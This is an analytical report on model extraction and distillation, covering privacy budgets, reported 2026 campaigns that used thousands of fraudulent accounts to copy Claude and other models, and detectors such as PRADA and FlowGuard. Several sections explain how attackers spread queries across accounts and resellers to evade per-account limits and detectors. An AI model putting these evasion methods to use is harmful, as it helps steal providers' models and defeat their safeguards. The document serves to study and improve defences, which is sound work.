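When ε is small, differential privacy makes the outputs almost equally likely with or without any one person's record, so they reveal little about that person. This protects records in a database but doesn't prevent anyone from copying a model. A model's general behaviour should depend very little on any single record, so an attacker could copy it closely while learning almost nothing about individuals. Extraction defences borrow differential privacy's budget accounting, so they have the same problem when attackers pool budgets across identities.

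If two users each receive an answer with a privacy loss of ε, and the system draws the noise independently, the probability of seeing both answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing one record can change each probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so it can change the product by a factor of up to e^(2ε). For k users the factor is up to e^(kε), a total privacy loss of up to kε. If ε is 1, removing a record can make one user's answer up to about 2.7 times as likely, but it can make the pooled answers of ten users up to about 22,000 times as likely.

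*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023), a system for answering several analysts' queries on one private database, gives general bounds on the privacy loss when all the analysts collude. Their joint loss is at least the largest individual budget and at most the sum of the budgets. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which sets privacy budgets for measuring advertising, proves a similar upper bound for colluding parties, but counts each budget twice if they use each other's public information to design their queries.

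The joint loss can be well below kε. For services that add independent Gaussian noise to every answer, Burnat calculates that it grows roughly with the square root of k, using a looser form of the definition that allows a small probability δ that the loss exceeds ε. With ε = 1 per account and δ = 10^−6, Burnat gives a joint loss of about 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty. Those figures leave out the second term of the preprint's upper bound, and including it raises them to about 3.9 and 10.7. The second term grows in proportion to k and exceeds the first beyond around 190 accounts, so the square-root rule understates this bound for large campaigns.

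A provider can even keep the joint privacy loss at the largest individual budget by correlating the noise. Suppose ten users ask the same question and average their answers. If the noise in each answer is independent, averaging cuts its variance to a tenth. Zhang and He prevent this by computing one noisy summary of the data and adding more noise to it for each user. Averaging then reduces only the added noise, not the noise in the shared summary.

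*Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) defines a formal requirement called collusion resistance, under which the results of any group of analysts must satisfy the privacy guarantee of the member with the largest budget. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) similarly keeps a group's combined budget within a constant factor of the largest budget of any one member.

Correlated noise is less useful against extraction, where the accounts divide different questions among themselves instead of repeating one. Unless a shared summary covers all the questions the attacker needs, the provider must release more summaries, and their privacy losses add up. Zhang and He therefore limit the total loss for the whole database as well as the loss for each analyst.

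*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) applied a per-user leakage budget directly to extraction. Its service makes users solve a computational puzzle before they receive an answer. The service estimates the privacy loss from each user's queries and makes the puzzles harder when the total exceeds what an ordinary user would have reached. In a test on handwritten digits, 10,000 typical queries took 84 seconds instead of 74, while an attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated photographs needed about 21,300 seconds.

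Dziedzic and colleagues suggest making the required time grow exponentially with a user's excess. This rewards splitting, because ten accounts that each have a tenth of a large excess do far less work in total than one account with all of it. They argue that their defence still works against fake accounts, because the attacker has to solve the puzzles for each one. They add that, in a Sybil attack, the service could set the work required for each query without regard to the user's history. Splitting would then leave the attacker's total work unchanged. They did not test this version.

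### One cap for everybody

A provider can restore the bound by limiting the total number of queries across all identities. If that total is below Q, an attack that needs Q queries can't succeed, however many accounts the attacker has. A closed service with a fixed list of n customers can achieve the same by setting each customer's limit B so that nB is less than Q. This doesn't work for an open service, because n grows whenever someone signs up.

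Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Big Bird*, argue for a common privacy budget in a proposed web standard for measuring advertising. The standard lets an advertiser learn, from noisy totals, how many people saw an advertisement and later bought something. Each person's browser keeps a separate budget for every website that requests such measurements. They also show that separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. For example, a shoe shop and a hat shop might base their bids for advertising space on earlier measurements, and a news site might use those bids to choose which shop's advertisement to display. The hat shop's results can then influence the data that the shoe shop measures, and the shoe shop can learn more than its own budget permits. A common budget counts the information released to all the shops together, so its bound remains valid.

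The drawback of a common budget is that anyone who can open enough accounts can use it up. Tholoniat and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious site automatically redirects a visitor through many domains it owns, and each domain uses up its own allowance. In their example, a browser has a common budget of 4 and allows each website 0.5, so eight domains could exhaust the budget in one visit. Honest sites would then receive empty reports until the next period.

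The same arithmetic applies to a model. In the earlier example, a useful copy took a million queries, spread over 100 accounts. If all customers share a cap just below a million, those accounts can no longer extract the model, but they can use up the cap and shut out everyone else. A thousand honest customers making a thousand queries each would also use it up. For the linear classifier, the service would have to close after 663 queries. The cap also has to last as long as the model is worth copying, because if it reset each month, the attacker could resume where the last allowance ran out.

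Tholoniat and colleagues considered simpler ways to keep attackers from exhausting the budget. Limiting the number of requests works poorly because most requests release no private information, so a limit strict enough to stop attackers would also obstruct honest sites. Limiting how much budget sites can use in a short period stops sudden attacks but not slow ones. Their design sets quotas for the sites that show advertisements and the sites where people buy things. It also limits how many new domains can obtain quotas after a single user action, such as a click, and they suggest a limit of two or three. An attacker then has to attract real visitors and get them to act, and can't do more damage just by registering more domains. The draft standard has adopted the design.

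This defence depends on the browser distinguishing deliberate clicks from automatic redirects. A model's API receives requests from software, and a legitimate program may send thousands without anyone clicking. Exhausting the common budget would also affect more people, because all of a model's customers would share one, while each browser has its own and an attacker has to exhaust them one at a time.

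A common cap can also leak information between customers, because a refusal reveals that others have used up the budget. Tholoniat and colleagues describe users who make a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. A newcomer whose request is refused can infer that the result was probably high, without using any of the budget. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns of a similar leak if providers check for extraction against one log of everyone's queries. To hide analysts' activity from each other, Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2012), in *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, designed a method in which one analyst's queries barely affect the answers others receive, even if those others collude or register several accounts. A hard cap lacks this protection, because customers' queries eventually cause others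 to be refused.

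## How documented campaigns spread their queries

In 2026 Anthropic and three US government agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American language models through thousands of accounts at a time. Anthropic's figures suggest that the average account in several of these campaigns sent fewer than 30 requests a day, far below the company's rate limits. Almost all the detailed numbers come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them.

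### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to get scores for training its own model.

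OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. A single account making a thousand requests a minute would send that many in less than two hours, so the number alone isn't evidence of a Sybil attack.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection. In a June letter to the US Senate seen by Reuters (2026), Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

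Two longer documents followed in September. The first was *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says that together they have taken billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

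Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, describes campaigns by seven laboratories. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It counts 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, made 3.4 million in 17 days, and the electronics company Xiaomi made more than 400,000 in 20 days. The other two laboratories are MiniMax and SenseTime.

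Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. The June letter's figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the September total includes all of the letter's exchanges, it leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the period the letter covers, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

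### Where the identities come from

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The accused laboratories generally reached Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations". A transfer station keeps a stock of accounts and forwards its customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

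These accounts belong to the reseller, so several attackers can use the same ones. After Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also found that some accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. A new attacker can therefore rent existing Sybil accounts instead of building up its own.

Customers who rent access through transfer stations pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, according to Lawfare, and they include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. At those prices, a fixed sum buys roughly three to ten times as many queries as it would from the provider. An attacker therefore pays less per query than an honest customer does, which undermines spending limits meant to make extraction expensive.

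The discounts have several sources. Transfer stations register accounts in bulk to collect the free credits that providers give new customers, and some sell logs of their customers' requests and Claude's replies. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a supply chain of specialists, including account farms, services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false credentials. Other suppliers resell unused quotas or exploit educational and corporate discounts. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups.

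Fraudulent accounts can get around several ways of counting customers at once. The first of Alibaba's two main pools had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies. A residential proxy passes traffic through a home internet connection, so each account can appear to come from a different household. A provider that counted by email address, card or IP address would have seen thousands of customers. Counting by organisation doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic also describes a Chinese operator of deceptive dating apps who used a "fleet of throwaway organizations".

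Stolen API keys are harder to recognise because each belongs to a real customer with a genuine history. The thief's requests count against the victim's budget and appear on their bill. In an extortion case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that a hacker had used one stolen key for about three weeks.

A flat-rate subscription costs less per request the more it is used, so subscribers save money by concentrating requests on one account, while customers who pay per request do not. Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies single out StepFun for organising its access around pools of employee accounts and balancing the load between them.

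Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic, cloud companies, or aggregators, which offer many developers' models over one connection. If each seller counts queries separately, a customer with accounts at several of them gets a full query allowance from each. The agencies describe central systems that route requests among these sellers and switch traffic automatically when a provider blocks one route. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) notes that these systems choose a route based on availability and remaining quota.

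Some of the companies had access to queries from real users. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showing those users Claude's answers. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges as training material. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users who reached its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later replayed their saved sessions to Claude. These requests can look much more like ordinary use than prompts written for extraction, because people wrote them for their own purposes.

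A company can obtain training data without sending any queries itself. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. No limit on SenseTime's accounts could have prevented that, because other people had made the queries. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company to collect such transcripts. It bases this partly on the service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not MiniMax's own.

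Providers have different rules on who may buy access. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). OpenAI said it forbids direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from permitted countries. The same parent company could therefore be a lawful customer of one American developer but need false identities to reach another.

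### Requests per account

Each account's average daily load is the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts, then by the number of days. The table uses Anthropic's "more than" and "almost" figures as if they were exact.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one relay | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
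| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction only | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, all traffic | 10 days | 3 million | 273 | up to 1,100 |

The last row assumes that all of Zhipu's traffic went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic mentions only in connection with reasoning extraction. The figure for Moonshot's relay may not represent its whole campaign either. The relay carried 30,000 requests a day, while Moonshot's total for May to July averages 250,000 a day. If all 250,000 had gone through the relay's 5,380 accounts, each account would have sent about 46 requests a day.

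Alibaba's average over the three months is harder to estimate. Dividing 151 million exchanges by 3,500 accounts and 92 days gives about 470 exchanges per account per day, but 3,500 is the number of accounts that produced the peak. With 5,000 accounts, roughly the size of the first pool, the average falls to about 330.

If many accounts were short-lived, these averages also understate how many requests each one sent per day while active. The accounts in the June letter sent about 1,150 requests each. That is about 26 a day over the full 45 days, but an account that sent the same number in only five days would have averaged 230 a day. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the campaigns in its February report, so their daily rates can't be calculated. Those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is fewer than 100 a day even if every account lasted only a week.

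A flat daily cap would have affected these campaigns very unevenly. The next table shows how many accounts each campaign would have needed to send the same number of queries under three possible caps, assuming it could split its traffic evenly and keep every account open.

| Campaign | Accounts reported | Cap of 1,000 a day | Cap of 100 a day | Cap of 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one relay | 5,380 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
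| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 25,000 | 640 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| Zhipu, all traffic | 273 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

A cap of 1,000 requests a day would have hindered only Zhipu, which would have needed at most 27 more accounts. A cap of 100 would have forced Zhipu to find thousands more, and Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day. That is a serious obstacle, but Anthropic had already counted almost 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's spring campaign. Even with a cap of ten, the Moonshot relay would have had more accounts than it needed. That cap would also make the service useless for many honest customers, since a coding agent can send ten requests in a few minutes.

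To keep a network of 20,000 accounts below 151 million requests in three months, a provider would have to limit each account to about 82 a day. Even that limit would be too high if Alibaba needed fewer requests. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent fewer requests than Anthropic lets a customer on its standard tiers send to one model in a minute. A spending cap could have been a tighter constraint than this rate limit. An account sending 860 requests a day would reach the lowest standard tier's cap of $500 a month if its average request cost more than about two cents, which is plausible for long coding tasks. At the Moonshot relay's rate, an account would reach the cap only if its average request cost about three dollars.

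These companies used so many accounts partly to avoid quotas, but also to get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers and to replace accounts that it closed. Anthropic suggests that DeepSeek balanced its load across accounts to increase throughput and reliability and to avoid detection. When a relay sends six requests a day through each account, there is very little to notice in any one of them.

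The agencies' warning signs also include new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum usage and accounts that run day and night without idle periods, according to Help Net Security. This pattern fits flat-rate subscriptions, which reward an operator for using each account as much as possible. A usage cap could reduce the value of each subscription, but would do little against a large pool of lightly used accounts. ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* (2026) adds that collection in a single subject could take from thousands to millions of queries over days or months, so some efforts would fit within one account's monthly allowance and others would need large pools of accounts.

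### Linking the accounts to a company

Showing that many accounts have one operator is easier than identifying that operator. In February Anthropic said it had used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to attribute each campaign with high confidence. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The accounts in the DeepSeek campaign showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggests a common operator but doesn't identify it. Anthropic says request metadata then led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in the Moonshot campaign, matched the public profiles of senior staff. Such matches would be strong evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the metadata, so readers can't check them.

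Anthropic linked the campaign to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This speed shows a well-organised operator, but an honest customer might also switch quickly to a better model, so the timing supports the attribution mainly in combination with the other evidence.

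Resellers make attribution harder. If one pool carries requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and unrelated customers, linking an account to Alibaba doesn't establish that Alibaba sent all of the account's requests, so investigators have to attribute requests individually. Errors could shift large numbers of exchanges from one company to another without changing the total. Anthropic describes a single reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

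The evidence in the relay cases is different because it comes from the content of the requests. Some were from people who thought they were talking to Kimi, and others were saved sessions with Xiaomi's models, which points to a company with access to those conversations. Even this isn't conclusive for Xiaomi, because many of the sessions came through third-party routing services that would also have handled them. Xiaomi's motive is more speculative. Anthropic suggests that the company may have launched one of its models with a free trial to gather developers' sessions for distillation, since most of the replayed traffic began as the trial was ending.

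The September advisory gives these accusations official support but isn't fully independent of them. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures of networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and repeat the finding that MiniMax switched models within 24 hours. Anthropic had reported both in February. The advisory also covers extraction from other developers' models and accuses StepFun, which isn't among the seven laboratories Anthropic accused.

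Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but anyone can download that model's weights from OpenAI's public release, so distilling it would not require a false account.

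The advisory and Anthropic's September report also emphasise different models. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top model for general customers, to train Kimi-K3. Johnson (2026) reports in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that Kratsios had made a similar accusation in June. Anthropic says the vast majority of requests in the Moonshot relay went to Opus, another Claude model. It names Fable as a target only for Zhipu, which gave up. Both accounts could be true if they cover different periods or access routes.

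The accusers claim less about the Chinese government's role than some headlines suggest. The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld notes is an inference, with no direct evidence that the state directed them. According to Fox News, Anthropic said in February that it had no evidence of direct government coordination. Resellers of American models do, however, operate openly in China.

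Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. China's foreign ministry called the White House's April accusation "slander", according to 4o4 AI's summary of an Ars Technica report. Neither addressed the account figures. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, reported the September figures as Anthropic's allegations.

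Anthropic also has interests in the matter. It competes with the companies it accuses, supports controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and argues that distillation undermines those controls. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, which is part of what Anthropic wants the government to address. Other critics object that the companies complaining have themselves used other people's work. Fortune (2026) mentions the February accusations alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid authors to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its traffic figures are correct.

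### How much the copied data helped

The accusers agree that distillation helped Chinese developers, but some make stronger claims than others. NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic says that rapid advances at these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips, so it can't fully replace computing power.

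The 151 million exchanges did not necessarily yield as many training examples, so their number is a poor measure of the benefit. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu in ten days of June went to cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already extracted. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems as well as to produce training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. All of this may still have been useful to the companies.

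The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. SecureWorld notes that they offer no independent accounting. According to the only public count, DeepSeek's earlier campaign involved 150,000 exchanges with Claude. At a dollar each, those would have added $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. This estimate excludes data from other American models. By "true cost," the agencies may also mean what American companies spent developing the copied abilities, which would be far more than DeepSeek paid for access.

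Anthropic says its own distillation research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use. It also reports that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about them. These findings make it plausible that the campaigns were worthwhile. To measure the gain directly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the copied exchanges and compare the results. Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes such a comparison for Qwen, Kimi or any other accused company's model.

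The accusations have affected policy despite the uncertainty. A commentator named Qian told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs increasingly shape how Americans see technological competition with China, "whether fully substantiated or not".

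## Detectors that judge one account at a time

If a fixed budget can't separate attackers from heavy users, a provider can also examine what each account sends. Researchers have built detectors that raise an alarm when an account's queries differ too much from ordinary use. The provider can then close the account or give it wrong answers. The number of queries an attacker can send from one account before triggering the alarm acts as a query budget B. The simulation argument applies to this budget too, because someone with enough accounts can stop using each one before its alarm and still collect every answer.

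### PRADA and the distances between queries

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed a detector that later papers still use for comparison. It targets attackers who have a few real images and make more by altering them. They move each image a fixed step in a direction calculated from their half-finished copy of the model, so many queries lie at the same distance from an earlier one. Honest customers' images lack this regularity. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between them to roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as distances between random points in a bounded space do.

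For each account, PRADA works as follows.

1. When a query arrives, PRADA measures its distance to the account's earlier queries that received the same label, and keeps the smallest distance. For images it uses the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.
2. It adds that smallest distance to a list, D. To save memory, it compares new queries only with a selection of the old ones, leaving out those that were unusually close to something already in the selection.
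3. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W from the rest.
4. If W falls below a threshold δ, PRADA raises the alarm.

The statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are constants based on where the values of a normal sample would be expected to fall. W is close to 1 if the distances look normal. A cluster of identical distances lowers it.

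Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and German road signs. The table shows how many queries each of three attacks made before PRADA raised an alarm.

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Road signs, δ = 0.87 | Road signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, then a search for the decision boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Steps away from an image's current class | 120 | 430 | 430 |
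| Larger steps towards a random class | 130 | missed | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker began sending constructed inputs. Against the digit classifier, the attacks in the last two rows began with 100 real images, and PRADA detected them after only 20 or 30 altered ones. On road signs, the larger steps happened to produce distances that looked normal, so PRADA missed the attack until the researchers raised the threshold.

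The higher threshold made false alarms more likely. Juuti and colleagues split each simulated honest customer's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50, and at δ = 0.94 about 0.1% of the blocks set off an alarm. If the alarms fell evenly across customers, roughly one customer in nine would trigger at least one. That figure excludes a test that imitated a car photographing the same sign as it approached, which caused many false alarms because the pictures resemble one another, as an attacker's do.

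PRADA also relies on the attacker constructing inputs. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated an attacker who queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing and an object classifier with photographs of other objects. The distances between these queries looked normal, so PRADA was insensitive to the attack.

### What changes when accounts share the work

An attacker with a single account can hide the regular distances between queries by adding dummy queries until the distances follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues calculated that a 1,600-query attack on the digit classifier would need 14,274 dummies, and that a 6,680-query attack on the road-sign classifier would need 41,160. These are lower bounds because the researchers chose suitable distances without making images to match them. Several simple ways of making those images, including adding random noise, failed to fool the detector.

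Using more accounts takes far fewer queries than adding dummies. PRADA doesn't test an account until it has recorded more than 100 distances for it, so 16 accounts can each send 100 of the 1,600 queries without being tested. The road-sign attack needs 67 accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough clients can circumvent PRADA.

A provider could start testing sooner, but W is unreliable when calculated from only a few distances. The attacker can also remove the pattern by spreading related images across accounts. The 1,600-query attack starts with 100 real images and doubles its collection four times, so each original ends up in a family of 16 related images. If each of the 16 accounts sends one image from every family, the fixed steps between related images don't appear in any account's list, and the distances that do appear are mostly between unrelated images.

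The same problem affects any detector that looks for suspicious pairs of queries. Suppose a campaign contains P such pairs and the attacker assigns its queries at random to k accounts. Both members of a pair land in the same account with probability 1/k, so each account contains P/k² pairs on average. With ten accounts, each has on average a tenth of the queries but only a hundredth of the suspicious pairs.

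The number of requests per account varied widely across the documented campaigns. The relay that Anthropic linked to Moonshot sent about 56 requests through each account in ten days, too few for a test that starts after 100. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged around 1,150 requests each, enough to start the test, but PRADA would first need a meaningful measure of distance between two pieces of text.

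### Accounts as the price of an attack

In *SEAT*, Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) assumed that an attacker who loses an account will open another, so they measured their detector by the number of accounts an attacker has to use. SEAT uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each query into a list of numbers, to measure how similar two queries are. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), it relies on extraction queries having a different pattern of similarity from ordinary ones. HODA, another detector from the same period, compares how hard an account's queries are for the model to classify with the difficulty of ordinary queries.

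The number of accounts an attacker needs is more useful to a provider than a detector's detection rate. PRADA detected the attack in the table's second row on both models, but the attacker still received 119 answers from the digit classifier before the alarm. If a detector closes each account after n queries and a new account costs c dollars, an attack that needs Q queries costs about cQ/n dollars in accounts. At a dollar per account and 100 queries before closure, a 10,000-query attack costs $100. If the detector catches every account but only after 1,000 queries, the same attack costs $10.

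Some attackers would finish without losing even one account. In an experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues, an attacker copied a digit classifier with 100 queries, before PRADA would have run its first test. The attacker used Jagielski and colleagues' method of also training on unlabelled images. The copy was 98% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original.

### Puzzles that grow harder with use

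Dziedzic and colleagues' own defence, the calibrated proof of work described earlier, sets harder puzzles for users whose queries reveal more than usual about the model, but it does not raise an alarm.

The service uses PATE, a method from differential privacy, to estimate how much a query reveals. It divides the training data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each, with 250 teachers for the digit classifier. The teachers then vote on every query. If nearly all of them agree, no single training example could have influenced the answer much, so the estimate is low. A photograph of a dog sent to a digit classifier would probably divide the teachers, which would raise the estimate.

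The service keeps a running total of these costs for each user. The puzzle's target solving time grows as a^x, where x is the absolute difference between the user's total and the total expected for an honest user. Dziedzic and colleagues used a = 1.0075. To solve the puzzle, the user must find a string that, when appended to the server's challenge and hashed, gives a result beginning with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

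Dziedzic and colleagues summarise the effect of the puzzles as up to 100 times the computational effort for attackers and less than twice the effort for honest users, but their detailed results vary more. The table shows how many times longer querying took with the puzzles than without them.

| Model | Honest user | Attacker with images from another dataset | Attacker with images of the right kind |
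|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.14 | 289 | 1.14 |
| House numbers | 1.03 | 40 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.23 | 161 | 1.24 |

An attacker with the right kind of images does no more puzzle work than an honest customer, because their queries look the same. Such attackers also made more accurate copies. On CIFAR-10, their copy reached 91.7% accuracy after 8,000 queries, while a copy made with images from another dataset reached 64% after 9,000. The puzzles therefore mainly hinder attackers with poor data, who already make worse copies.

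Opening a new account resets the running total. With a = 1.0075, the puzzle time doubles for every 93 units of excess cost, so an account with an excess of 930 gets puzzles that take about a thousand times as long as at the start. Splitting the same excess evenly across ten accounts only doubles the puzzle time on each.

Dziedzic and colleagues also propose ignoring the user's history, but have not tested this. It would remove this advantage, but an attacker with the right images would still face the same proof-of-work as everyone else.

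### Looking for accounts that work together

Some researchers tried to measure what several accounts had learned together. Kesarwani and colleagues described a monitor for this in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*. According to *FDINet*, the monitor keeps local stand-in models and measures either the information gained from the queries or how much of the input space the queries cover. The stand-ins use a lot of memory, and the monitor may raise many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues add that an honest customer can also explore a large part of the input space, and that the method suits simple models such as decision trees but not deep neural networks.

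The provider also has to work out which accounts to monitor as a group. Among 20,000 accounts there are about 200 million pairs and 27 quintillion groups of five, too many to check. Treating all customers as one group doesn't help either, because the honest customers of a successful service will together cover most of what the model can do.

*FDINet* looks for signs that accounts are using the same extraction method. For each class, the provider selects training examples that the model classifies with high confidence. At each layer of the model, the detector compares the activity a query produces with the activity those examples produce. The resulting list of distances is the query's feature distortion index. One classifier uses the index to separate attack queries from legitimate ones. Another looks for accounts with similar distortion, because queries from the same extraction strategy tend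 to be distorted in similar ways.

The FDINet paper reports that 50 queries were enough to raise an alarm with 96% average confidence on road signs, and that the detector identified colluding accounts with more than 91% accuracy. That accuracy would be hard to use on a large service, because if a test were wrong about 9% of pairs, comparing every pair among 20,000 accounts would produce about 18 million errors. Similar queries also don't prove that one person controls the accounts. Two strangers who download the same attack software may send queries with similar distortion, and one attacker can use a different method for each account.

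### The same queries from one account and from a hundred

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when an attacker splits a fixed number of queries across accounts. The paper studies intrusion detection systems for energy networks, where an attacker could use a copied model to practise disguising malicious traffic. Its detector assesses each query by its content, regardless of which account sent it.

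FlowGuard uses a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a smooth, reversible path between random noise and real data. The researchers trained it on the same kind of data as the protected model. To score a query, FlowGuard follows the path backwards to the noise and calculates how likely the query would be if it came from the real data. It blocks any query whose score is below a threshold. An earlier detector, *SAME* (2023), also scores individual queries. It hides part of an image and uses a network trained on the protected model's data to reconstruct it.

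The experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures and a classifier with 85% accuracy. The researchers created 200 attack queries with each of two methods, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which train a network to generate inputs instead of collecting real ones. They sent the 200 queries from one account, then spread the same number over 100 accounts, two each. They used 200 ordinary pictures to measure false alarms.

| Attack | Detector | Caught, 1 account | Caught, 100 accounts | Honest queries flagged |
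|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | PRADA | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| MAZE | FDINet | 54.5% | 50% | 53% |
| MAZE | FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17% |
| DisGUIDE | PRADA | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DisGUIDE | FDINet | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DisGUIDE | FlowGuard | 100% | 100% | 17% |

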